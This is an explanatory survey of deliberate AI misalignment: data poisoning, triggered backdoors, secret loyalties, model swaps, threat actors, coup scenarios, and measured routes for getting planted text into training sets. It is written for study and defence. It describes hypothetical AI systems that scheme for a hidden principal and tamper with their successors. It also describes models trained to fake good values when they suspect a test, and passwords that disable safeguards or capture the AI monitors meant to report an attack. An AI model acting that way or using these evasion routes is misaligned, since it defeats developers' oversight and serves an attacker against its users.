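# Deliberate misalignment of AI models: data poisoning, planted behaviour and what such attacks cost

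## What it means to misalign a model on purpose

An AI model is misaligned when its aims or behaviour depart from what its developers and users intend. Someone deliberately misaligns a model by corrupting the material it learns from, or by retraining or altering the model itself, so that it acts against its developers or users. The attacker could be a foreign intelligence service, an employee or a lone outsider. The subject overlaps with computer security, which has long dealt with tampered software, and with AI alignment research, which has mostly focused on models that become misaligned unintentionally. Most of the current concern is about large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. They learn from enormous amounts of text written by strangers, and companies and governments now give them work that an adversary would like to influence.

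A model can become misaligned without anyone intending it. In the experiments of *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), language models trained on synthetic text about misaligned AIs became less aligned themselves. The web already holds plenty of similar text, such as science fiction and worried essays, written by people who meant no harm to any model. But an adversary could publish the same kind of text in bulk to misalign models on purpose, and the resulting model might look no different. Deliberate and accidental misalignment differ in their source, which can't always be determined by examining the finished model. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is close to a borderline case. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, in July 2025 it was consulting Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour, said it was unintended,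 and attributed it to the model's knowledge of its own origins.

Whether misalignment is deliberate or accidental still matters a good deal for defence. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* (a "schemer" is a model that hides its real aims from its overseers) considers what changes when there is a human adversary. An attacker has to reach the training process from outside, through data, code or accounts that defenders can lock and log, whereas a training accident crosses no such boundary. The threat of punishment may also deter a person. But a person can study the defender's tests and keep revising the attack until the tampered model passes. The essay also argues that an attacker who wants a model loyal to one particular person must solve a version of the alignment problem, and could fail at it just as developers do. That seems right for broad hidden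 aims, but it applies much less to a narrow planted habit, such as one fixed answer to one cue, which requires no deep control over the model's goals.

### The making of a model, and where an adversary could reach in

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes deep learning, the method behind current general-purpose models, as learning from examples instead of hand-written instructions. A model is a large network of connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. When the model makes mistakes in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights. A security team can search ordinary software for a line of code that shouldn't be there, but with a trained model it has only the weights to inspect, because nobody wrote the resulting behaviour down.

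Developers start by collecting training data. Programs called crawlers copy web pages, and developers add public datasets, encyclopedias and code repositories. An adversary needs no password at this stage, only to publish or edit something that a crawler will pick up. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, rates collection as typically the most exposed stage.

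Developers then filter the data, discarding duplicates, spam and poor-quality pages, and put the rest into a uniform format. An outsider can only hope that planted material survives this step, while an insider could change the filtering rules or add material after the filters have run. Hershkovitz notes that cleaning can also remove the surface oddities that would have revealed the tampering.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict what comes next in the surviving text. Every document, including any planted ones, slightly changes the weights. An outsider can do nothing more at this stage. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, call poisoning from outside a "spray and pray" operation, since the attacker can't control whether the material gets through or has the intended effect. Someone with access to the company's systems could add data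 directly, change the training settings or edit the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a developer who discovers poison late can't easily start again.

A pretrained model continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant or agent. Developers fine-tune the model, or train it further on a smaller set of examples. They then adjust it according to people's ratings of its answers, and often set it tasks and reward success, a method called reinforcement learning. An adversary could change the examples, the ratings or the rule for giving rewards. Post-training datasets are small and focused, which makes them easier to influence than the web. They are also mostly private, and Banerjee and Aarne conclude that an attacker would generally need inside access. The exceptions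 are a few public datasets and the thumbs-up ratings that some systems learn from, which outsiders can game. Banerjee and Aarne also think it likely that companies vet post-training data less strictly than web text, though this is a guess about private practice.

At release, the developer either runs the model on its own servers or makes it an open-weight model by publishing the weights for anyone to download and alter. An attacker at this stage would change the model file itself. Banerjee and Aarne worry about a "model swap", in which someone trains a corrupted version elsewhere and replaces the genuine one with it. Mistakes in an open-weight model are also harder to undo, because the developer can't recall the weights.

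Other people then fine-tune the model for their own field or train smaller models on its answers, and the new models can inherit a flaw in the original. An adversary who attacks at this stage needs no access to the original developer. Hershkovitz describes corrupted models that appear on sharing sites under names nearly identical to those of genuine models and deceive developers who trust the name.

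A related technique does not involve training. Many deployed systems fetch documents while they answer, and a false document can mislead them. The model's weights do not change, and deleting the document removes the source of the error, unless a developer has since trained on the contaminated material.

### Poisoning, backdoors and secret loyalties

Data poisoning means putting material into a model's training data to change how the model behaves. Suppose an admirer of an imaginary brand, Alder Tea, publishes hundreds of web pages that call it the natural choice, and a crawler collects them. If a model later trained on those pages recommends Alder to everyone who asks about tea, the poisoning has worked. This behaviour is fairly easy to notice because it appears whenever someone asks about tea.

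A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A cooking assistant with an Alder backdoor might recommend teas fairly unless a request mentions a lighthouse, and then push Alder. The trigger can also be a situation rather than a specific piece of text. Another assistant might push Alder whenever someone is planning a wedding, however they phrase it. Poisoning is one way to create a backdoor, but an attacker could also create one by editing weights. Poisoned data can also produce a plain bias with no trigger.

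A secret loyalty is a planted disposition to advance a particular person's or group's interests covertly, across varied situations. An assistant with a secret loyalty to Alder doesn't depend on a particular trigger or repeat a set phrase. It lists Alder first when a café owner asks for a menu, and dwells on the faults in rivals' terms when the owner asks it to compare suppliers' contracts. It never explains why. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) calls the beneficiary the principal. The paper includes secrecy in its definition because governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with a loyalty that a developer documents openly.

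Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties by activation breadth and action breadth. Activation breadth is the range of conditions under which the loyalty operates, from a single password to every conversation. Action breadth is the range of things the model may do to serve it, from producing one fixed output to acting on its own judgment. A simple backdoor that serves a principal counts as a very narrow secret loyalty under this scheme, so the two terms overlap in the literature. Most of the alarm is about broad loyalties. Banerjee and Aarne, who reserve the term "secret loyalty" for models that need no specific trigger, thought at the time of writing that models still lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for someone else, but might acquire them in the near future.

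### Sabotage, subversion and theft

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish model sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from model subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A competitor who got the cooking assistant to botch its recipes would be sabotaging it, while the admirer of Alder Tea is subverting it. Banerjee and Aarne expect sabotage to be relatively easy to catch, because benchmarks and performance monitoring detect a loss of capability. They consider political bias the easiest form of subversion to find, because evaluators can ask the model politically sensitive questions many times. Backdoors are harder to find, since they can stay inactive throughout an evaluation, and Banerjee and Aarne regard secret loyalties as the most severe long-term threat.

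Misaligning a model is different from stealing it. Security engineers divide their work into confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody has tampered with anything) and availability (the service keeps running). Stealing a model's weights breaches confidentiality but leaves the original answering its users as before, whereas poisoning or altering a model breaches integrity and may not involve seeing any secrets. Controls that stop weights from leaving a data centre therefore don't stop a crawler from collecting a poisoned web page. Banerjee and Aarne complain that integrity has no equivalent to the detailed framework for protecting weights from theft published by the research organisation RAND.

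Machine-learning researchers and security engineers use different terms for poisoning attacks, which can mislead anyone who reads work from both fields. Machine-learning researchers, whose convention Hershkovitz follows, call poisoning that degrades a model indiscriminately an "availability attack" and keep "integrity attack" for targeted changes. Security engineers call both kinds breaches of integrity.

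### The first backdoors, and how to measure one

Attacks on learning systems began with spam filters, which attackers could train to block legitimate mail, and later reached systems that detect viruses and network intrusions. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced backdoors in deep neural networks, using image classifiers that misread any picture containing a small mark that the attacker chose. Its traffic-sign classifier mistook more than 90% of stop signs with a sticker for speed-limit signs, and it made the same mistake with a real stop sign near the researchers' office. The backdoor also partly survived retraining. After the team took a backdoored network trained on American signs and retrained it on Swedish ones, it correctly classified 74.9% of clean images but only 61.6% of images with the sticker. Researchers then applied the idea to text, where a trigger can be a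 specific word, a sentence or a style of writing (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*). While a backdoor in an image classifier could only produce a wrong label, one in a language model could change what the system writes or does.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered tests in which the planted behaviour appears. If the cooking assistant pushes Alder in 92 of 100 requests that mention a lighthouse, the rate is 92%. The figure needs a baseline, because an untampered model sometimes does the same thing by chance. In the Swedish experiment, an untampered network also lost accuracy when the sticker appeared, falling from 72.7% to 70.2%, so about two and a half points of the backdoored network's thirteen-point drop would probably have happened anyway. The rate also doesn't measure how likely the trigger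 is to appear in use, or how likely the poison was to get into the training data.

A model can have a very high attack success rate and still pass every ordinary test. Gu and colleagues defined the attacker's task as two conditions. The tampered model must reach the customer's minimum accuracy on the customer's own test images, and it must give a different answer from an honestly trained model on any input that contains the trigger. These conditions don't conflict if no test image contains the trigger. In their experiment with handwritten digits, the honestly trained network misread 0.50% of clean images and the backdoored one 0.48%, yet the backdoored network mislabelled more than 99% of images with the trigger. They contrast this with an earlier attack on collaborative training, in which poisoning 10% of the data made a model misclassify a whole category 99% of the time. That attack didn't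 use a trigger, so a routine accuracy check would probably have exposed it.

With language models the attacker has an even greater advantage, because nobody can test every possible input. If a trigger appears in one of every ten million ordinary requests and the developer tests the model on 10,000 of them, the chance that at least one test contains the trigger is about one in a thousand.

The remaining quantity to measure is the amount of poison, and researchers do this in two ways. The poison count is the number of poisoned documents. The poison rate is their share of all the training data. Take 250 poisoned documents among one million: the rate is 0.025%, or one document in 4,000. Put the same 250 among one billion and the rate falls to 0.000025%, one in four million, although the attacker has done no more work. (Some studies calculate the rate by words or word fragments instead of documents,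 so percentages from different papers may not be comparable.)

A larger training set is harder to poison if the attack needs a fixed percentage of the documents, but not if it needs a fixed number. To poison 0.025% of the documents, an attacker must plant 250 in a set of one million and 250,000 in a set of one billion. If 250 are enough for either set, the attacker has no extra work, while the defender of the larger set has a thousand times as much text to search. Earlier researchers studying pretraining assumed that the adversary controlled some percentage of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption and rejected it, finding that the number needed is nearly fixed.

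## Who could do it, and what threat analyses say they would gain

If 250 documents can plant a backdoor, almost anyone could afford to try, since even a student with a website could publish that many. Adversaries differ much more in how much access they can get to a developer's systems, how long they can keep trying and what they would want from a corrupted model. Nobody has measured how likely any of them is to try. The available estimates come from threat analyses, in which researchers reason from motive, access and the history of espionage.

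Two organisations have done much of that reasoning. Dave Banerjee and Onni Aarne wrote their analysis for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and Tom Davidson wrote his for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how societies might handle very capable AI. The two analyses reach similar conclusions, but they aren't independent, since Banerjee and Davidson both helped write *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*.

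### Four adversaries

An adversary's position relative to the company matters more than its size, because it decides which stages of training are within reach.

| Adversary | Access | Resources | Likely aim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders, from lone hobbyists to terrorist groups | Public web pages, code repositories and datasets; user ratings | Small budgets, modest skills | Attention, political influence, or a way around a model's safeguards | They can't tell whether their material reaches training or has any effect |
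| Insiders (employees and contractors) | Training data, filters and sometimes the weights | Close knowledge of internal systems, but only their own time and expertise | Ideology, a grievance, or work for a foreign service | Logs, colleagues and the threat of prosecution |
| State-backed groups | Everything an outsider has, plus hacking and recruited insiders | Large budgets and skilled teams that can work for years | Intelligence, sabotage, military advantage | Exposure, which brings diplomatic costs and possible retaliation |
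| The developer's own leadership | Nearly everything, with authority to override controls | The company's staff, computers and AI systems | Commercial or political power | Staff who would have to help, or fail to notice |

Banerjee and Aarne think state-backed groups are the most likely to attack a leading model. Intelligence services have the motive and the money, and they have already targeted nuclear programmes and industrial control systems. But each service has a limited number of undisclosed software flaws it can use to break in, and may not want to waste one on a minor target. Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders and terrorist organisations as moderately likely to make an attempt, although they expect terrorists to manage only crude poisoning of public datasets. These ratings cover only the likelihood of an attempt, and the paper gives no probabilities for them.

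Prosecution should deter insiders more than anyone else, but it is unsettled whether the law covers all of them. American espionage law clearly applies to an employee who tampers with a model for a foreign government. As far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has tested whether the main computer-crime statute covers an employee who uses access granted by the company to corrupt a model for some other reason.

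Banerjee and Aarne leave ordinary cybercriminals off their list because ransomware and data theft pay better for less work. They consider one money-making scheme, in which an attacker biases a model that investment firms use, buys the favoured shares first and waits for the price to rise, but they think it is too unpredictable to be worth the trouble. Hershkovitz includes cybercriminals and corporate competitors, and argues that poisoning often has a lower barrier to entry than conventional hacking. The two lists conflict less than they seem to, because Banerjee and Aarne consider only the most advanced models, while Hershkovitz also considers shared model files, small specialised models and the documents that deployed systems look up. Making one bank's fraud detector overlook one pattern would be far easier for a criminal than poisoning a leading chatbot.

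By May 2026 Banerjee's emphasis had shifted to state actors and the leaders of AI companies, who are the main concern in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*. Senior executives and technical leads can reach the training systems, use versions of the models that never refuse a request, and bypass monitoring. They will also be among the last people whose jobs AI takes over. Banerjee expects several states to have covert insiders at the leading companies by the time AI automates AI research. If that's right, the rows of the table overlap, because an employee may also be working for an intelligence service.

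Fairly few people are plausible candidates for a model's secret loyalty. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority candidates, mostly senior officials and company leaders, and another 500 to 2,000 if the list includes every technical insider. These are rough guesses, but they show one way in which a deliberate attack is easier to look for than an accident of training. An auditor can test a model for favouritism towards 25 named people, but nobody can list all the ways a model might go wrong by itself.

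### What the attacker would get

Banerjee and Aarne place subversion on a scale from ideological bias through basic backdoors to secret loyalties. Even ideological bias, the mildest form, could do damage if officials across a government relied on the same biased model for briefings and intelligence assessments. This bias is easier to find than to remove, because later training may suppress its open forms and leave subtler ones in place. Banerjee and Aarne also warn that an official test for bias would quickly become political, since people disagree about which answers are neutral.

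One imagined backdoor attack takes place in 2028. Chinese intelligence operatives steal the credentials of engineers at a leading AI company, study how it filters its training data and plant poisoned code in public repositories. The company's next coding agent then writes subtle security flaws, but only when the software appears to be American. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies adopt the agent. Nine months pass before anyone notices, and by then nobody can tell which code is sound, so companies have to rewrite years of work. Such an attack would appeal to intelligence services because it saves effort. They already plant flaws in software one target at a time, and defenders often repair them, whereas a single corrupted agent could plant flaws across an entire economy.

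In a blog post written before the IAPS analysis came out, Banerjee expressed doubts about this scenario. A trigger as broad as "American software" would go off so often that somebody would quite plausibly catch it before release. An obscure trigger would be safer for the attacker, but the backdoor would then affect only software that contained it. Operatives could place the trigger in chosen targets, but they would have to get into those targets first, so the backdoor would save them much less work.

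A secret loyalty might escape that trade-off, because the model itself would judge when it was safe to act. This is the best reason for putting it at the top of the scale, though it is also the most difficult for an attacker to carry out. Banerjee says the danger depends on training being able to reliably give a model a chosen disposition, and on other people finding it difficult to prove the disposition is there. Banerjee finds both assumptions plausible but is fairly unsure about them.

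The first assumption could easily fail. Suppose an attacker wants a model that behaves normally except on questions about Korea, where it favours the North's position. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* considers the possibility that the model instead learns to support authoritarian governments everywhere, which would expose the attack. Banerjee thinks this probably won't hold attackers back, and cites two experiments in which planted loyalties stayed within their intended bounds. But that evidence comes from narrow loyalties, which are less dangerous and are the only kind researchers have built so far. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, it is still unknown whether current methods can produce a model that decides for itself when and how to serve its principal.

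A planted loyalty also has to survive later training. If an attacker plants one in the ninth month of a year-long training run, the remaining three months of legitimate training could wear it away. Banerjee concludes that the attacker would also have to train the model to resist correction, perhaps by pretending to have the right values whenever it suspects a test. Waiting until the training run ends wouldn't solve the problem, because companies keep updating their models after release.

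### Poisoning and the simpler routes

Banerjee and Aarne rank data poisoning above other ways to corrupt a model, mainly because they think the alternatives are easier to detect. If a saboteur sets some of the weights to zero, anyone who inspects the weights can see the zeros. If the saboteur adds random noise, the model's prediction errors jump, and engineers can compare them with the records that developers routinely save during training. An attacker who poisons public data also needs no inside access.

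This argument is weaker than it appears. Zeroed weights and random noise damage a model, but someone who wanted to subvert it would have no reason to use either. A careful attacker would fine-tune a copy and leave its general abilities intact, so there might be no jump in errors to notice. Banerjee also suspects that developers, who are in a hurry, may not run the checks their records make possible.

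Banerjee and Aarne make an exception for the model swap, and Forethought goes further. Its research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which the author calls rough, describes a swap as probably the easiest path to a secretly loyal AI wherever companies don't reliably prevent one. The author suspects that the leading companies currently don't reliably prevent swaps. The attacker could fine-tune the replacement on a private machine, without disguising the training data to get it past a filter. In some cases, changing the model's standing instructions might be enough. The replacement would also never have gone through the company's own audit.

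The easier route depends on the attacker. Outsiders can't swap a file they can't reach, so poisoning is their only real choice unless they steal credentials, which make them close to insiders and open up every other route. The operatives in the 2028 scenario already have persistent access to the company's systems, so it is a little odd that they go back to public code repositories to plant their poison. They might want to leave fewer traces inside, and they might also want the effect to last. A routine comparison with the approved file could reveal a swap, and the next release replaces the swapped file anyway, whereas developers may reuse poisoned data for several generations of models.

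Poisoning web text is open to most people, but it also seems to lead to lesser harms. Banerjee and Aarne consider it unclear whether it could produce a sophisticated loyalty, since that may need more precise control than an outsider has. An outsider also plants the poison early, and every later stage of training is another chance to remove it. A hobbyist might therefore manage to plant a backdoor, but making a model scheme on someone's behalf would probably take an insider, a state or an executive.

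Banerjee expects even those attackers to wait, because instilling a loyalty will probably be too difficult for one researcher without substantial help from AI, and the reward is greatest once models can pass the loyalty on. The natural plan is to gain access later to the company's automated researcher and tell it to do the work. Banerjee had already rated this the most dangerous route in *Secretly Loyal AIs* (October 2025), which describes capable systems that would research new kinds of backdoor for malicious people.

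*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* treats this as somewhat reassuring, because the attacker would have to type a fairly plain request, and the company could watch for it. Such monitoring might work against an engineer, but it would do much less against executives, who by Banerjee's own account can bypass it. Waiting also carries risks for the attacker that the post doesn't weigh. A foreign service with a recruit inside a company today may not have one in two years, and the company's security may have improved by then.

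### From a corrupted model to a seizure of power

The gravest forecasts concern coups. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by Forethought in April 2025. Coups have so far needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, so enough refusals could stop them. AI systems that could do those jobs would remove the need to persuade anyone. A head of state or a company could openly build an AI workforce that obeyed one person, or a few people could keep the strongest capabilities to themselves. The paper also warns that someone might hide loyalties in systems that everybody else trusted. Data poisoning is a possible way to plant such loyalties.

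Forethought's January 2026 note describes three attacks. The one with the shortest path to disaster is a secret loyalty that needs no password. The model always pursues its hidden goal, which might be to advance one person's interests and spread the same loyalty to other powerful AIs. In the scenario, the company hands nearly all of its AI research to the model, which tampers with its successors' development so that they share the loyalty. In time, every superintelligent system the company owns serves the same person, and those systems eventually seize power.

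A loyalty could also lie dormant until a password activates it. An insider would introduce the password once AI is doing almost all the company's research, and each copy of the model that reads it would pass it on to the copies it works with. Once most copies are activated, they would corrupt the next generation as before. A dormant loyalty would be harder to find in advance, but the attacker would need someone in place at the right moment.

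In the last attack, a password removes the model's safeguards, so that it carries out whatever instructions follow. The model has no hidden goal. It would give an insider expert help without ever refusing, and the insider could use it to put a secret loyalty into later models. The insider might also use the same password to take over the AI monitors that would otherwise report the attack. Forethought rates this attack as much less worrying than the other two, but possibly much harder to defend against.

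All of these scenarios require several steps, and every step has to succeed. Each generation of AI systems might copy the loyalty slightly wrong, and small errors could build up until the systems served nobody in particular, which might be no better for everyone else. Rival companies are another obstacle. Banerjee points out that if one company's model is secretly loyal to a particular person, its competitors' models probably aren't, and a government could have the models check one another's work. This protection would fail if someone compromised every leading company, or if one company got far ahead of the others, which Banerjee thinks is more likely than not. The January note gives only one clause to the final step, from loyal systems to actual rule over a country. That step depends almost entirely on the argument about coups, and on how many soldiers' and officials' jobs AI has taken over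 by then.

### Whether models are still too weak

Forethought believed in January 2026 that these attacks could be catastrophic only once AI matched human experts at AI research. Banerjee and Aarne likewise thought that models at the time couldn't yet scheme on someone else's behalf. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* names three abilities, any of which might be enough for catastrophe: automating AI research, superhuman persuasion, and control of robots or other physical systems. Banerjee expects automated research to come first and calls the danger from persuasion fairly speculative.

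Research has moved quickly since then. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, collects what the companies had disclosed by November. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, AI writes more than 90% of the code added to the company's codebase. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and about 30,000 agents were working there at any one time. The report also cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably with help from AI systems inside the company.

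These figures make it hard to argue that models are too weak at AI research for the threat to matter. Models also have the opportunity to interfere with training. According to Pistillo and colleagues, agents now generate and filter pretraining data and supply the reward signal in post-training, which is where a disloyal model would want to interfere. People see very little of what the agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff read about 50 of those, or at most one in every million of all transcripts.

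Forethought's chains require more than expert skill, though. In the two versions with a secret loyalty, AI has taken over almost all of the research, which hasn't happened. People still choose the general direction of the work and decide whether to train or release a model. Pistillo and colleagues also see this changing. In one recent Anthropic project, the agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful task left for a person was setting the direction. The companies expect to complete the handover between 2027 and 2028.

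Skill at research also doesn't show that a model could keep a secret for months while monitors read its reasoning. Banerjee regards concealment as the least certain of the conditions for catastrophe. But models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and standard alignment evaluations have failed to distinguish models in commercial use from ones that researchers had deliberately misaligned, Pistillo and colleagues report. Still, nobody has shown a model holding a broad loyalty through successive generations. Early in 2026, one could doubt the worst cases because models weren't good enough at research. By the end of the year, the remaining reasons for doubt were the difficulty of concealment and the decisions that people still make themselves.

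The same evidence makes AI models themselves plausible attackers. Banerjee and Aarne include misaligned AI agents among their threat actors, because a model that acquired the wrong aims by accident might tamper with its successor to preserve them. The original flaw would be unintended, but the tampering would be a deliberate attack with no human attacker involved.

### The developer as a suspect

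The people in charge of a model are better placed than anyone to corrupt it, though threat analyses usually treat the developer as the victim. Banerjee and Aarne note that these insiders can present unusual access as a business need and influence the reviews that might catch them. The precedents they cite are the frauds at Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen. Volkswagen is the closest match, since its cars ran software that detected an emissions test and cut emissions only during the test. Hundreds of people might have to keep quiet about something similar at an AI company today, but that number falls as AI agents take over the engineering.

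Customers can have a milder version of the same worry, and an American court has accepted it. In February 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the military's use of Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, and designated the company a supply-chain risk. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model doing work that the department believed it had contracted for, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

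A reasonable fear about the future was enough. The feared manipulation would have supported limits that Anthropic had openly argued for, so it would not have been a secret loyalty. But the same reasoning could extend to any developer that can change a model after a customer depends on it, as developers usually can.

In August a federal judge in California had reached the opposite result on a parallel designation, finding that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on the use of AI. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the California case concerned section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, while the Washington case concerned section 4713 of title 41. In September the government told the appeals court that the two designations were distinct actions and that the company's victory in California therefore didn't help it in Washington (MLex, *US government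 says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*, 2026).

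## Measurements of how outsiders' text reaches training data

Several research teams have measured the odds that "spray and pray" poisoning reaches a training set, without planting any poison on the live web. They estimate how many pages an outsider could write on, how many of those pages crawlers copy, and how many copies remain after filtering. Most of this work uses Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages from which most open training sets are built. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris et al., 2026) reports that the web portions of GPT, Llama and several other model families are also based on it. Poison on a page that the crawler never fetches is wasted, because no later step can add the page.

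### Expired addresses and Wikipedia snapshots

Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that the attacker could alter the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could do this in practice, beginning with collections of captioned pictures used to train image models. Maintainers of these collections usually publish a list of web addresses instead of the pictures, because of cost, privacy and copyright, and each user downloads the pictures afresh. Some of the web domains later expire, and whoever buys one can put a different picture at the old address. Anyone who downloads the collection after that gets the new picture with the old caption.

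At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each hold hundreds of millions of pictures, for $60 a year. For LAION-400M that is about 40,000 pictures. Carlini and colleagues bought a few expired domains from each of ten collections, left them empty and recorded the requests they received. In six months they logged more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. On a private copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 pictures was enough to make a model mislabel a chosen image in 60% of cases. They also searched two of the collections for signs of an earlier attack and found none. The closest match was a domain speculator who had replaced the pictures with an advertisement.

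Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way, because developers train on complete copies that it makes on a published schedule. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit that is live when a copy is made stays in that copy. From records of past edits, the team estimated that an attacker with good timing could have got malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. An attacker is unlikely to corrupt that many articles, since Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusers, so the 6.5% is more useful as the average chance that one well-timed edit ends up in a copy.

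After hearing from the team, the maintainers of six collections published a cryptographic hash for each picture, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The team also added an optional fingerprint check to the most popular download tool. People might leave it off because a strict check would discard most of the usable data. Of 2.9 million pictures from a 2018 collection that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly, because websites often resize and re-encode pictures. Three more collections released after the paper first appeared had no fingerprints. Wikipedia's researchers also acknowledged their problem. Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back for a day so that editors could repair it, but report no change.

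Fingerprints help only when somebody has a trusted original to compare with. Nobody has one for the whole web, where most training text comes from.

### The chance that a comment gets through

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open training set behind the Olmo 3 models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines how an attacker could plant text in the rest by commenting on websites that let strangers do so. Automated accounts could post the same claim under thousands of articles, much as propaganda networks already do to influence human readers. The paper estimates the chance that text posted this way ends up in a training set by multiplying three probabilities.

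The first is the chance that a page has comments at all. The team checked 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl archive and found signs of comment software in the code of 3.4% of them. The sample already leaves out sites that keep crawlers away, because a crawler had collected every page in it.

Next, a program converts each web page to plain text. This removes menus and other clutter, and sometimes comments too. The planted comment remained in 71.9% of cases.

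The last probability, 5.5%, is the chance that a page passes filtering, and is the product of three pass rates. Rule-based filters, which check things like length and repetition, passed 28.8% of the pages. Filters for English passed 40.4% of those, and a program that scores the quality of writing passed 47.1% of the pages that were left. The table shows what happens to a million crawled pages at each stage of the whole process.

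| Step | Share that passes | Pages left out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% | about 24,400 |
| The page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | about 7,000 |
| The page passes the English filters | 40.4% | about 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | about 1,300 |

The overall chance is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but the measured factors multiply to 0.13%, which is also the figure in its results.)

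The team simulated all of this, because posting falsehoods under real articles could have harmed the sites and their readers. They replaced existing comments in the stored copies with question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words, then ran the altered pages through the software that prepares Dolma 3. They also set up a private blog, posted comments on it and confirmed that the comments appeared in the text a crawler would collect.

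This design tests the software well, but the simulation has no moderators or spam filters to remove comments. The 3.4% is therefore the share of pages with comments, and the share where a stranger's comment would stay up must be smaller. It could be much smaller, because an appendix reports that of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429 (23%) let visitors post without an account. These counts are hard to reconcile with the main sample, which has fewer pages in total, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. If the 23% is right, the overall chance for an attacker who doesn't create accounts falls to about 0.03%.

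If each page has a 0.13% chance of working, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor. But 96.6% of those pages have no comments and a program could skip them, leaving about 6,500 comments to post. If only 23% of comment sections are open, the program would have to check about 820,000 pages, but it would still post roughly the same number of comments. Moderation would be a bigger obstacle, because if moderators deleted nine comments in ten before the crawler arrived, the attacker would have to post about 65,000. That is probably still feasible with automated accounts.

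I would be more doubtful about the 250.

The figure of 250 comes from experiments with whole poisoned documents, whereas each of these comments is a few dozen words at the bottom of a page about something else. Measurements of the pipeline can't show whether 250 such comments would change a model. Graf and colleagues studied that question separately by training small models.

The planted text had little effect on whether pages passed the filters. Pages passed 7.2% of the time with their original comments and 5.5% with the poison, a difference the team didn't consider significant. The filters grade whole pages, so whether a comment under a good article gets through depends mostly on the article. This probably also explains why the comments' chances barely improved when a language model revised them over several rounds to get them past the filters.

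The full-scale version of this pipeline provides a rough check on the simulation. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports a starting pool of 252.6 billion documents. The rule-based filters removed 76% of the pool and the English filter another 2.5%, leaving 21.5%. In the simulation, only 11.6% of the pages with planted comments passed the same two stages. Pages with comments may pass less often than average, or the simulation may somewhat underestimate how many pages pass.

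### Advertisements and machine rewriting

Buying advertisements doesn't work as a way to put text on thousands of other people's crawled pages. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 crawled pages and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't do. When the team loaded 10,000 pages in a browser, most slots filled, but three quarters of them held sealed frames whose contents don't become part of the page's text. Another 5.6% contained readable text, none of it written by an advertiser. The study covered only advertisements that outside networks place automatically, not sponsored articles, which a site publishes as its own text.

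Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text into cleaner prose before training on it. To test how this affects poison, the team added several kinds to pages that had already passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase the pages. Garbled text survived in 1.2% of the documents. When the poison was a backdoor pairing a trigger with harmful answers, the harmful content survived in 70% of documents but the trigger in only 6.7%. False claims that one company was better than its rival survived in 65.3%.

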